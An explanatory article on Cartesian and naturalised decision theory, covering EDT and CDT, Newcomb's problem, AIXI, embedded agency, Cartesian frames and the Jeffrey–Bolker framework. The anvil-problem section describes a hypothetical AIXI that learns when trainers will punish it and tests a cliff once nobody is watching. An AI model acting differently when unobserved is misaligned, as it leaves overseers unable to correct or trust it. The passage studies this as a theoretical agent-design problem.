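# Cartesian and naturalised decision theory, and the problem of logical uncertainty

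## What a decision theory computes

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. It usually starts with an agent that faces a set of options, each leading to particular outcomes, and picks the option whose outcomes look best. A theory that separates the agent from the world in this way is called Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. A naturalised theory instead treats the agent as a physical part of the world it acts on, and the agent's choice as another fact about that world.

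Moving from the Cartesian picture to the naturalised one is hard. To weigh its options, an agent has to suppose that it takes each of them in turn, although it will take only one. If the agent is a program, which option it takes is a mathematical fact, like the millionth digit of pi, and an agent can be uncertain about either. Uncertainty about facts that logic or computation already determines is called logical uncertainty.

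### Expected utility

An action is one of the options open to the agent. An outcome describes how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about, and its utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent believes something. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. The agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility.

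In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

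Reasoning by dominance fails here because studying changes how likely she is to pass. Decision theorists say that one action dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. If the states are passing and failing, having fun dominates studying, because she is better off having had fun whether she passes or fails.

Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret "if" in "the probability of passing if she studies". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will too, because it suggests that the coin favours heads, but the first toss has no effect on the second. An action can likewise be evidence of a good outcome without helping to produce it, and the disagreement is over whether the agent should count that evidence in the action's favour.

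### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts it. It uses the ordinary conditional probability P(e|a), the probability of outcome e given action a, which is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of a. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action would bring about. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, wrote both theories over one small model, in which a hidden state s stands for whatever the agent cannot see when it chooses. The hidden state may influence the action as well as the outcome, and the action influences the outcome:

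P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a|s) P(e|s, a)

EDT picks the action with the highest value of

Σₑ P(e|a) u(e), where P(e|a) = Σₛ P(e|s, a) P(s|a)

and CDT picks the action with the highest value of

Σₑ P(e|do(a)) u(e), where P(e|do(a)) = Σₛ P(e|s, a) P(s).

Here u(e) is the utility of e, and Σ means a sum over all outcomes or all hidden states. The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's calculus for interventions on causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The expression do(a) means that an intervention sets the action to a. This removes every arrow pointing into the action, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and the factor P(a|s) drops out of the product. The arrows leading out of the action remain, so it still has its effects.

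After the cut, the two formulas differ in a single term. EDT weights the hidden states by P(s|a), treating the action as evidence about the state, whereas CDT weights them by P(s), the agent's belief about the state before conditioning on the action. EDT also requires P(a) to be above zero, because calculating P(s|a) involves dividing by P(a). Leonard Savage's older framework takes the probability of each outcome under each action as given.

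### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories give different answers is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

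| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. Suppose the agent initially considers full and empty equally likely, the predictor errs with probability 0.01, and utility is money in dollars. By Bayes' rule, the box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. EDT therefore values one-boxing at 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars and two-boxing at 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars.

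Under CDT, the probability that the box is full stays at one half whatever the agent does. One-boxing is then worth 500,000 dollars, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000 dollars. Two-boxing would still be worth 1,000 dollars more with any other prior.

In this model, P(a|s) is a probability that the agent assigns to its own action, and with these numbers it gives itself even odds of one-boxing. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to any theory that allows this, arguing that a person who is still deliberating has no degree of belief about what she will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce, a defender of CDT, replied that she can reasonably have one, and that CDT doesn't require it anyway. EDT does require it, because its formula divides by P(a).

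The main argument for one-boxing is that people who one-box nearly always leave with a million, people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand, and the agent wants only to be rich. Two-boxers answer that the one-boxers got rich because they were offered better boxes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people in economy, though that is no reason to buy the more expensive ticket. The same textbook gives another argument for two-boxing that is harder to dismiss. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so you know her advice before she gives it.

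Some causal theorists concede that a rational person who expected to meet the predictor would cultivate a disposition to one-box, but they still hold that the act of one-boxing is a mistake. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two boxes, 21.3% favoured one, and nearly half favoured neither.

EDT also has an awkward case. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts both fond of cats and ill, and an agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Half the population is infected; 80% of the infected pet the kitten and 20% of the healthy do. EDT assigns petting a value of −7 and refraining −2, because petting is evidence of infection. Petting doesn't cause infection, so CDT assigns the two options −4 and −5 and permits the agent to pet the kitten.

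Ellery Eells tried to rescue EDT here by arguing that a self-aware agent already has the bad news, because it can feel its own fondness for cats, so petting one adds no evidence. Critics replied that some agents lack that much insight into their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of rational choice should cover them too.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin

In a Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. The version in Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, has these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

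| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Now suppose the players are two identical deterministic agents, and each knows that the other is identical. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same situation.

A causal reasoner notes that neither player can affect the other, and lets p be the chance that the other cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defecting is worth one point more for every value of p, so the agent defects, its twin does the same, and each gets 1. The opposing argument is that the twins cannot choose differently, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0, which need one player to cooperate while the other defects, will not happen. The agent will get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it should cooperate.

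An EDT agent also cooperates in this game, and the opponent doesn't have to be exactly like the agent for this to hold. If the opponent matches the agent's move nine times in ten, the expected value under EDT is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, with each prisoner serving as the other's predictor. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or "a pattern of bits in a computer", and the other prisoner is the most readily available one. The replica need not be a good one, because with a million at stake against a thousand, EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the agent thinks the prediction is more than 50.05% reliable. Lewis himself would defect however alike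 the prisoners were, and would take both boxes for the same reason.

Soares and Fallenstein disagree, arguing that CDT respects the causal separation between the twins but overlooks the logical fact that the same procedure, run twice on the same input, gives the same answer. Functional decision theory uses this connection by having the agent choose as if it were setting the procedure's output wherever the procedure runs.

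### Programs, self-reference and proof

The logical connection is easiest to state if the agent is a program, A(), that returns an action when run. The environment can also be a program, E(), that computes the outcome. For the twins, E() runs A() once to get the first player's move and again to get the second player's, then looks up the first player's payoff in the table and returns it. The agent's code is entirely contained in the environment's code.

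An agent that reasons about such a world needs a description of its own source code, the text of the program as its programmer wrote it. At first sight this looks impossible, since the text would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The way out is a trick named quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It works in English too:

Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

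Anyone who follows that instruction writes out the whole instruction. The text contains only one quoted fragment and a recipe for rebuilding the full text from it. A program can rebuild its own source code in the same way and then treat the code as data.

The remaining tool is proof in a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines under the rules, so a machine can check it. Peano arithmetic is a standard formal system for the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction. Induction is the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of zero and carries over from each number to the next.

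Statements in Peano arithmetic are about numbers, so expressing facts about programs requires an encoding. The logician Kurt Gödel devised one that gives every string of symbols its own number. A program's source code then has a number, and so does a step-by-step record of the program's run. "A() outputs cooperate" becomes the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a complete run of A() ending in "cooperate". If A() does stop with that output, the statement can be proved in Peano arithmetic, because a proof can consist of the record and a check of each step.

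Some facts about a program can be proved without running it. In the twins' game, Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = cooperate, then E() = 2" from the way E() calls A() twice, whatever A() returns. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a reasoner may know the laws of logic and a program's full source code and still not know what the program outputs. The program may take longer to run than the reasoner has, or it may be the reasoner's own.

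Suppose A() returns "defect". Then "A() = cooperate" is a false statement of arithmetic, like 2 + 2 = 5, and Peano arithmetic refutes it. To choose well, the agent must still evaluate cooperating. The student with her exam could imagine not studying while leaving the rest of the world unchanged. A() cannot do the same, because it would return something else only if a fixed computation had a different result. It is therefore unclear what "if I did otherwise" means for an agent that is part of the world it describes.

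## The Cartesian agent and the boundary around it

A Cartesian theory assumes a meaning for "if I did otherwise" by starting from a function that gives an outcome for every action, including those the agent will not take. To find out what would happen if it did something else, the agent evaluates the function at another input. If the outcome also depends on things outside the agent's control, the function takes the state of the world as a second input. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility (the arg max).

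### Savage's framework

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this picture its standard form in the 1950s. His theory has states, which the agent does not influence, and consequences, which it cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe a driver choosing between two roads, with numbers for how much she likes each result:

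| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The seaside road makes her late in rain and offers a good view only in sun. If she gives rain a probability of 0.2, cloud 0.3 and sun 0.5, the seaside road is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.2 and the highway is worth 5. She can use the same three probabilities in both rows because the weather doesn't depend on her route.

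Savage knew that such a table leaves things out. He called the simplified problem a small world and contrasted it with a large world whose details the agent may lack the concepts to describe. The best act in the small world may not be the best in the large one.

Everitt and colleagues write the Cartesian rule, which they call Savage decision theory, as: choose the action a with the highest value of

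Σₑ Pₐ(e) u(e)

Here Pₐ is a probability distribution over what the agent will perceive if it does a. The driver can work out her Pₐ from the table and the forecast. They consider the separation accurate for a program that plays chess, go or video games, because the game receives no information about the program except its moves. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows something more about the agent, and the description of the problem doesn't determine Pₐ. EDT and CDT use the same rule, but EDT takes Pₐ to be P(e|a) and CDT takes it to be P(e|do(a)).

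### AIXI

Savage's agent begins with a list of states and their probabilities. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a Cartesian agent that has to learn how its environment works. It is a mathematical definition that no computer can run. At each time step t, the agent outputs an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. AIXI aims to maximise its total reward up to and including a final step m.

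Its hypotheses about the environment are programs. Each program q reads actions and writes percepts, and it must write each percept before it reads the next action. All of them run on one fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that can run any program. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so every extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of weighting in 1964, and it favours simple explanations. As percepts arrive, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced different ones. The weight behind a whole sequence of percepts, given a sequence of actions, is

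w(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that write e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ

and at step k AIXI chooses

aₖ = arg maxₐₖ Σₑₖ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) w(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The calculation runs from right to left. For each possible complete future, AIXI multiplies the total remaining reward by the weight. It then sums over the last percept, which it cannot choose, and takes the maximum over the last action. It repeats these two operations for each earlier step, back to the present. Each later maximum sits inside the sums over earlier percepts, so AIXI's later actions can depend on what it has seen by then.

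Suppose one lever always pays 0.4, AIXI has never tried a second lever, and only two programs fit its history. In the shorter program the second lever never pays, and in the other, which is one bit longer, it always pays 1. The shorter program has twice the weight, so AIXI gives the second lever a 1/3 probability of paying. With one step left, AIXI pulls the first lever, because 0.4 is more than 1/3. With two steps left, starting with the first lever is worth 0.8. Starting with the second is worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.93, because AIXI can stay with it if it pays and switch to the first if it doesn't. AIXI therefore tries the second lever first, without needing a separate rule for exploring.

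As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal in the limited sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. It doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. This kind of optimality is close to a restatement of AIXI's definition, and stronger results need further assumptions. If the environment is computable and never stops producing percepts, AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities, but only for the actions it takes.

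Good predictions don't guarantee good rewards, because an early mistake may be irreversible. AIXI's average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start only if some policy can achieve this in every environment under consideration. No policy can do this in all computable environments. For example, if the agent must choose between two doors, the left door may lead to zero reward forever in one environment and the right door in another, so no policy is safe in both.

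AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Over all computable environments this is a very weak property, because every policy has it. For any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice where they first differ and gives the other no reward. AIXI's behaviour also depends on which universal computer defines the program lengths. A bad choice of computer could put most of the weight on a program that ends all reward as soon as the agent departs from some fixed routine. AIXI would then keep to the routine, provided it gave some reward, and never find out that departing from it would not end the reward.

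### Four assumptions

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. The comparison combines four assumptions, and a different part of the theory depends on each.

Alexei's button presses are inputs to the game, so every sequence of presses has a definite result. AIXI likewise gets its counterfactuals by running programs on actions it will never take, which is as easy as running them on the action it does take. Its fixed percept channel also determines what counts as evidence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the cryptographer Wei Dai argued about this in the comments on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*. Dai thought an agent could convert all its sensory data into one digital format, and saw no need to do without a boundary. Yudkowsky asked how such an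 agent would cope with a new sensor, and suggested letting the agent treat arbitrary events in its own memory as observations.

Alexei is larger than the game he is playing, so he can hold all of it in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any sequence of button presses. He is logically omniscient, meaning that he is certain of every logical consequence of what he believes. He can therefore use ordinary Bayesian learning, starting with a complete set of hypotheses, one of which is true, and ruling out the rest. An agent smaller than its world can't store even one complete hypothesis about it, so AIXI's convergence result no longer applies.

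Alexei needs no self-model, because he can treat himself as an indivisible atom that never changes. AIXI's formula takes a maximum at each later step on the assumption that AIXI will still be there, choosing the best action on the basis of an intact history. AIXI never has to predict its own behaviour from facts about its hardware, and it can plan backwards from the last step without reasoning about its own reasoning.

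AIXI is uncomputable, because calculating its weights exactly would require knowing which programs eventually produce a given output, and no general method can determine that. The environments it considers are all computable, so none of them can contain or simulate AIXI. This prevents the contradiction that would arise if a computable agent tried to predict every computable environment. One of those environments could run the agent's code, compute which percept the agent expected, and produce a different one.

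AIXI's theory doesn't cover a world containing a second AIXI, since each would lie outside the other's hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) discuss two variants that relax the separation between agent and environment: joint AIXI, which predicts its actions together with its percepts, and reflective AIXI, which brings agent and environment to the same level of computability.

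An agent can satisfy some of these assumptions without the others. A chess program has fixed inputs and outputs and needs no self-model, but it is computable and far too small to store every possible game. Hutter's AIXItl is computable because it considers only programs up to a length l and a running time t, but it keeps the other three assumptions. Its computation takes roughly t × 2^l steps, so it is still larger than anything it can model, and it cannot model another AIXItl with the same bounds.

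### The anvil problem

According to the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head out of curiosity, and that AIXItl would do the same. Their hypotheses describe which percepts follow which actions, but none describes an event that changes how the agent computes its actions. Both agents would therefore treat smashing their own computer as another untried action that might bring reward.

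Bensinger (2014) defends the argument in *The Problem with AIXI* through a dialogue with an imaginary supporter of AIXI. The supporter first suggests a sensor that reads the machine's own transistors. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the readings and still plan as if nothing could corrupt its memory. Connecting AIXItl's output to its source code would let it change itself, but *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* points out that the result would no longer be AIXItl.

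The supporter then proposes lowering the reward whenever AIXI lifts the anvil or goes near a cliff. Bensinger replies that this teaches AIXI to predict when people will press the punishment button, so it may test the cliff once nobody is watching. The trainers also can't punish it for approaching dangers they haven't thought of. The last proposal is to add programs that halt, or that endlessly write a special symbol for death. Bensinger objects that, after a long history of ordinary percepts, a program that keeps producing them will be shorter than one that also contains a rule for stopping.

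AIXI's standard definition already includes programs that stop writing percepts, so the probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die at that step, since it cannot act again without a new percept. They proved that an agent maximising reward values such a death exactly as it would value entering a state where the reward is always 0.

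The zero point of the reward scale then matters, which it normally doesn't. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are multiplied by 2^(−t), so always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to −2 and −1/3. The agent then prefers the risk, because dying, which has a value of 0, is better than any reward it can get.

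Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes certain it will survive, however dangerous its environment is. For example, AIXI might have a 10% chance of dying at each step in the true environment, but also consider a perfectly safe environment that produces the same percepts. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment against the safe one by 0.9, so after 50 steps they have fallen to about half a percent of their starting value. Only dying would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and AIXI can't learn from its own death.

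This certainty covers only the actions AIXI actually takes. If walking is safe and jumping off a cliff is fatal, an AIXI that only ever walks gets no evidence about jumping, and it may go on believing that jumping would kill it. It could therefore avoid the anvil if it began with enough weight on programs that stop when the anvil falls, but it is hard to see why it would begin that way. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match the chance of death. They think it is equally natural to read the shortfall as ignorance, since on that reading a program that stops has only failed to predict what comes next.

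Another way around the problem depends on a gap in AIXI's definition, which specifies what AIXI does only after histories it could have produced itself. The definition doesn't cover histories containing actions AIXI would not have chosen, such as an arm movement that an engineer caused with an electrode in its hardware. Under the obvious extension, AIXI treats the recorded actions as its own and plans from there. Tampering then teaches it nothing about the environment, because its hypotheses take actions as inputs and don't predict them.

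AIXI can instead ignore the record and work out from its percepts alone what it would have chosen at each step. If it then sees its arm do something else, its hypotheses about the environment have to explain the mismatch. When the tampering with its actions follows a computable rule, this version provably earns as much reward as ordinary AIXI would in an environment with the tampering built in. After some harmless experiments on its hardware, it should infer that damage there corrupts its actions, and that an anvil would corrupt them permanently. It still could not represent its choices as products of the hardware. The proof also assumes that the machine computes AIXI's choices exactly, which no physical machine can do.

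Readers of Bensinger's post disputed how much the anvil example shows. One suggested that if AIXI ran on several machines that shared data, it could watch one machine get destroyed, notice that it had lost sight and control there, and generalise. Another, posting as Cyan, wrote that children make the same kind of mistake unless their parents stop them. Bensinger agreed that a naturalised design wouldn't be sufficient alone. He also conceded that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI lacks a concept of death at first but eventually arrives at one.

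### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild keep the division between agent and environment, but treat it as one of many ways to describe the same world. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella:

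| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where it is true, and prevent it if some row contains only worlds where it is false. The agent controls the facts that it can both ensure and prevent. Here it controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains. If we add a third column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls whether it has an umbrella. It can still ensure that either it has one or the meteor strikes.

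Observation is also defined in terms of options. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when the fact is false. The agent in the table above can't observe the rain, but it could if the table also had the rows "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny". No agent can observe a fact that it controls, because it would need an option such as "carry an umbrella if and only if I'm not carrying one".

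A modeller can put the boundary elsewhere without changing the four worlds. With one row and four columns, the environment decides everything. With four rows and one column, the agent decides everything, including the weather. Garrabrant and colleagues use "externalising" for moving a choice from the agent to the environment, and "internalising" for the reverse. For example, a modeller can treat a football team as one agent facing its opponents, or treat a single player as the agent and the teammates as part of the environment.

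The theory doesn't tell an agent which of these frames to use. It takes the agent's freedom to choose among its options as basic and gives no rule for making the choice. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work. *Boundaries vs Frames* describes the main problem of decision theory as working out how to think of the world as a function of one's actions. Dividing the world into agent and environment does this and supplies all the counterfactuals, but the world doesn't come already divided. For an organism, the body's physical boundary is a reasonable start. An algorithm has no such boundary, and neither does an organism whose environment is predicting it.

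In the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, the recommended action depends on how we divide the agent from its environment. If the agent is one twin, its frame has two rows and two columns, and defecting is better in both columns. Internalising the other twin's move instead gives a frame with four rows and one column. If we then delete the two rows in which the twins act differently, the agent becomes the program that both twins run, and it can either cooperate, which is worth 2, or defect, which is worth 1. Both are valid Cartesian frames, but the first recommends defecting and the second recommends cooperating.

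## What it takes to describe the agent as part of the world

The twins' two frames conflict because a modeller decided where the agent ends. A naturalised theory describes the agent in the same terms as everything else, so nobody sets that boundary in advance. Anyone who wants to know the agent's options has to work them out from the description of the world.

### Definitions of a naturalised agent

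Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, their video-game player, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. They call agents like Emmy embedded. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of the environment. These features depend on each other. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts that she can change. A world much larger than Emmy may also contain copies of her, and her decision would then enter the world at more than one point.

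This list describes Emmy's situation, but nobody could calculate from it what she should do. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, give a mathematical definition, which they build in two stages. First they move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes the program it will run next, and the environment returns the program it will actually run, which may be different. An outside device still does the agent's computing, instantly and without limit. Then they remove the device, so that the environment computes the agent as well. The value of a history is now

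V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the environment at step t, ρ is the probability that the environment produces it, u is utility, γₜ is the weight on step t, and the sum runs over every possible πₜ. The formula has no separate symbols for actions and percepts. The best agent is the initial program π₁, up to some maximum length, that has the highest value.

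Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a computer with several memory tapes, one of which holds the agent. The computer reads and writes that tape as it does the others. They also describe an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The agent starts as a pattern in a small square, and it gets a utility of 1 for every step that one part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. A good initial pattern might avoid them by drifting away from its original cells, and after a few steps there may be no clear line between the agent and its surroundings.

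The agent in this model doesn't choose anything, because the environment computes whatever it does. According to Orseau and Ring, only the people who write the initial program exercise "genuine choice", and they are part of the environment too. The model maximises over the programmers' choice of program instead of the agent's actions, and the programmers still have a function that assigns a value to each of their options. The model also avoids the problem of self-reference, which arises because an agent that calculates the effects of its actions changes the world by calculating. The definition ranks programs by how well they would do, whether or not they reason about themselves.

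Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, starts from the agent's own point of view and sets two conditions on her model of the world. Richness requires the model to cover all of her reasoning, including her reasoning about herself. She must also have the same kinds of belief and desire about herself as about anything else. Austerity requires the model to leave out whatever she is certain is not the case. Both conditions concern how she thinks the world works, which may differ from how it does work, so her model can include gods if she thinks there might be gods.

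All three definitions count the agent's choice among the facts that make up the world, but only Herrmann's requires the agent to see it that way. Orseau and Ring's best program might have no beliefs about itself.

### Naturalised agents and bounded agents

An agent is bounded if it has limited time, memory or energy for reasoning. Being bounded is different from being naturalised, although real agents are both. In 1995 the computer scientist Stuart Russell defined a bounded optimal agent as the best program for a given machine. This program has to work within the machine's limits, but it is still outside the environment it exchanges signals with, so it is bounded and Cartesian.

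Herrmann studies the opposite combination. In his example, Hyperion, the sun god in an unfinished poem by Keats, is deciding whether to fight his rival Apollo. Hyperion has perfectly coherent beliefs and no limits on his reasoning, but he knows he is part of a world that follows natural laws. He therefore has to see his decision both as something he makes and as something that happens. Herrmann sets aside limits on computation to study this tension by itself. Demski and Garrabrant include both problems, since Emmy is smaller than her world.

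### Testing Savage's framework

Savage's theory fails both of Herrmann's conditions. The driver choosing between the seaside road and the highway had probabilities for rain, cloud and sun, but none for taking the highway, because Savage's agent has probabilities only for states. The theory also assumes that she knows which roads are open to her and doesn't represent how she found out, even though learning that an option exists can change a person's view of the world.

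Austerity fails because of the way Savage derived probabilities and utilities. He assumed only that the agent can rank acts, and proved that if her ranking meets certain conditions, she ranks acts as if by expected utility, with a unique set of probabilities for the states. The proof needs a very large collection of acts. Under the rectangular field assumption, the agent must rank every function from states to consequences, including those she thinks nobody could perform. Suppose the drive can go badly, fairly or well in each of the three kinds of weather. The driver must then rank 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 acts, though she has only two roads. With ten states and ten consequences, there are ten billion acts.

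The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that some of these acts conflict with the beliefs the method is supposed to measure. For example, one act might lead to nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and to peace if it doesn't. To consider this act possible, the agent would have to change her mind about what causes wars. Her ranking would then reflect her revised beliefs rather than her original ones.

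Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends Savage's division into acts, states and consequences. He reads all three as propositions, and takes the division as a rule about which propositions get probabilities and utilities in a given problem. The same proposition can be an act in one problem and a state in another. This answers the complaint that Savage treats acts as a different kind of thing from the rest of the world. The agent still has no probability for the act she is now considering, and Levi thinks she shouldn't have one.

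### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Jeffrey's own theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied much of the mathematics, uses propositions for everything. "It will rain", "I will take the highway" and "I am fairly sure that it will rain" all belong to one collection. If two propositions are in it, so are their negations and the propositions that join them with "and" or "or". Mathematicians call such a collection a Boolean algebra. The agent has a probability and a desirability for every proposition in it except the contradiction, which has probability zero and no desirability. The desirability of A is

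U(A) = Σᵢ U(A and Sᵢ) P(Sᵢ|A)

where the Sᵢ are mutually exclusive propositions that together cover every possibility. The result is the same however the agent divides up the possibilities.

The framework's main axiom is averaging, which applies when A and B can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must be indifferent among all three. For example, if A has a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.1, and B has a desirability of 0 and a probability of 0.3, then "A or B" has a desirability of (0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.4 = 2.5.

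Another axiom, impartiality, lets us infer probabilities from preferences. Suppose A and B are incompatible and equally desirable, and C is better than both and incompatible with either. If A and B are equally probable, the agent will be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". If B is more probable than A, she will prefer "A or C", because C accounts for a larger share of its probability. Impartiality requires this comparison to give the same result whichever proposition serves as C.

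Bolker proved that any ranking that satisfies these axioms and some technical conditions can be represented by a probability function and a desirability function. Unlike Savage's theorem, Bolker's singles out one probability function only if we add further assumptions, such as that desirability has no upper or lower limit.

The framework satisfies austerity because the agent ranks only logical combinations of propositions she already thinks possible. She never has to imagine how rain could cause a war. This changes which preferences are rational. Suppose she prefers a billion dollars to fine weather next week, and compares two gambles on a coin toss. Both lead to nuclear war on heads. On tails, one leads to fine weather and the other to the billion dollars. In Savage's theory she must prefer the gamble with the money.

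In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can compare "there will be a war or fine weather" with "there will be a war or I will get a billion dollars". Suppose that war has a probability of 0.001 and a desirability of −1,000, fine weather 0.5 and 1, and the money 0.000001 and 100, and that no two of them can happen together. The first proposition then has a desirability of about −1 and the second about −999, because if she learned that the second was true, she would be almost certain that there would be a war. Herrmann uses a version of this case, without the figures, to show that austerity makes a practical difference.

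The framework also comes close to satisfying richness, since the agent can have beliefs about her own acts and beliefs. However, it doesn't represent how she identifies her options. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", but the algebra doesn't mark which propositions those are, so whoever applies the theory has to specify them.

The Jeffrey–Bolker framework describes what an agent believes and wants, and it can be combined with different rules for choosing. Choosing the option with the highest U gives EDT, which was Jeffrey's original rule. Joyce formulated CDT over the same algebra by replacing P(Sᵢ|A) with a probability that reflects only what A would bring about. Two agents could therefore assign the same probabilities and desirabilities to the same propositions in Newcomb's problem, and one could take one box while the other took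 both.

### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

The framework gives the agent a probability for each of her options. Levi objects to this, with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that she doesn't give them probabilities at all. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defend the strong thesis.

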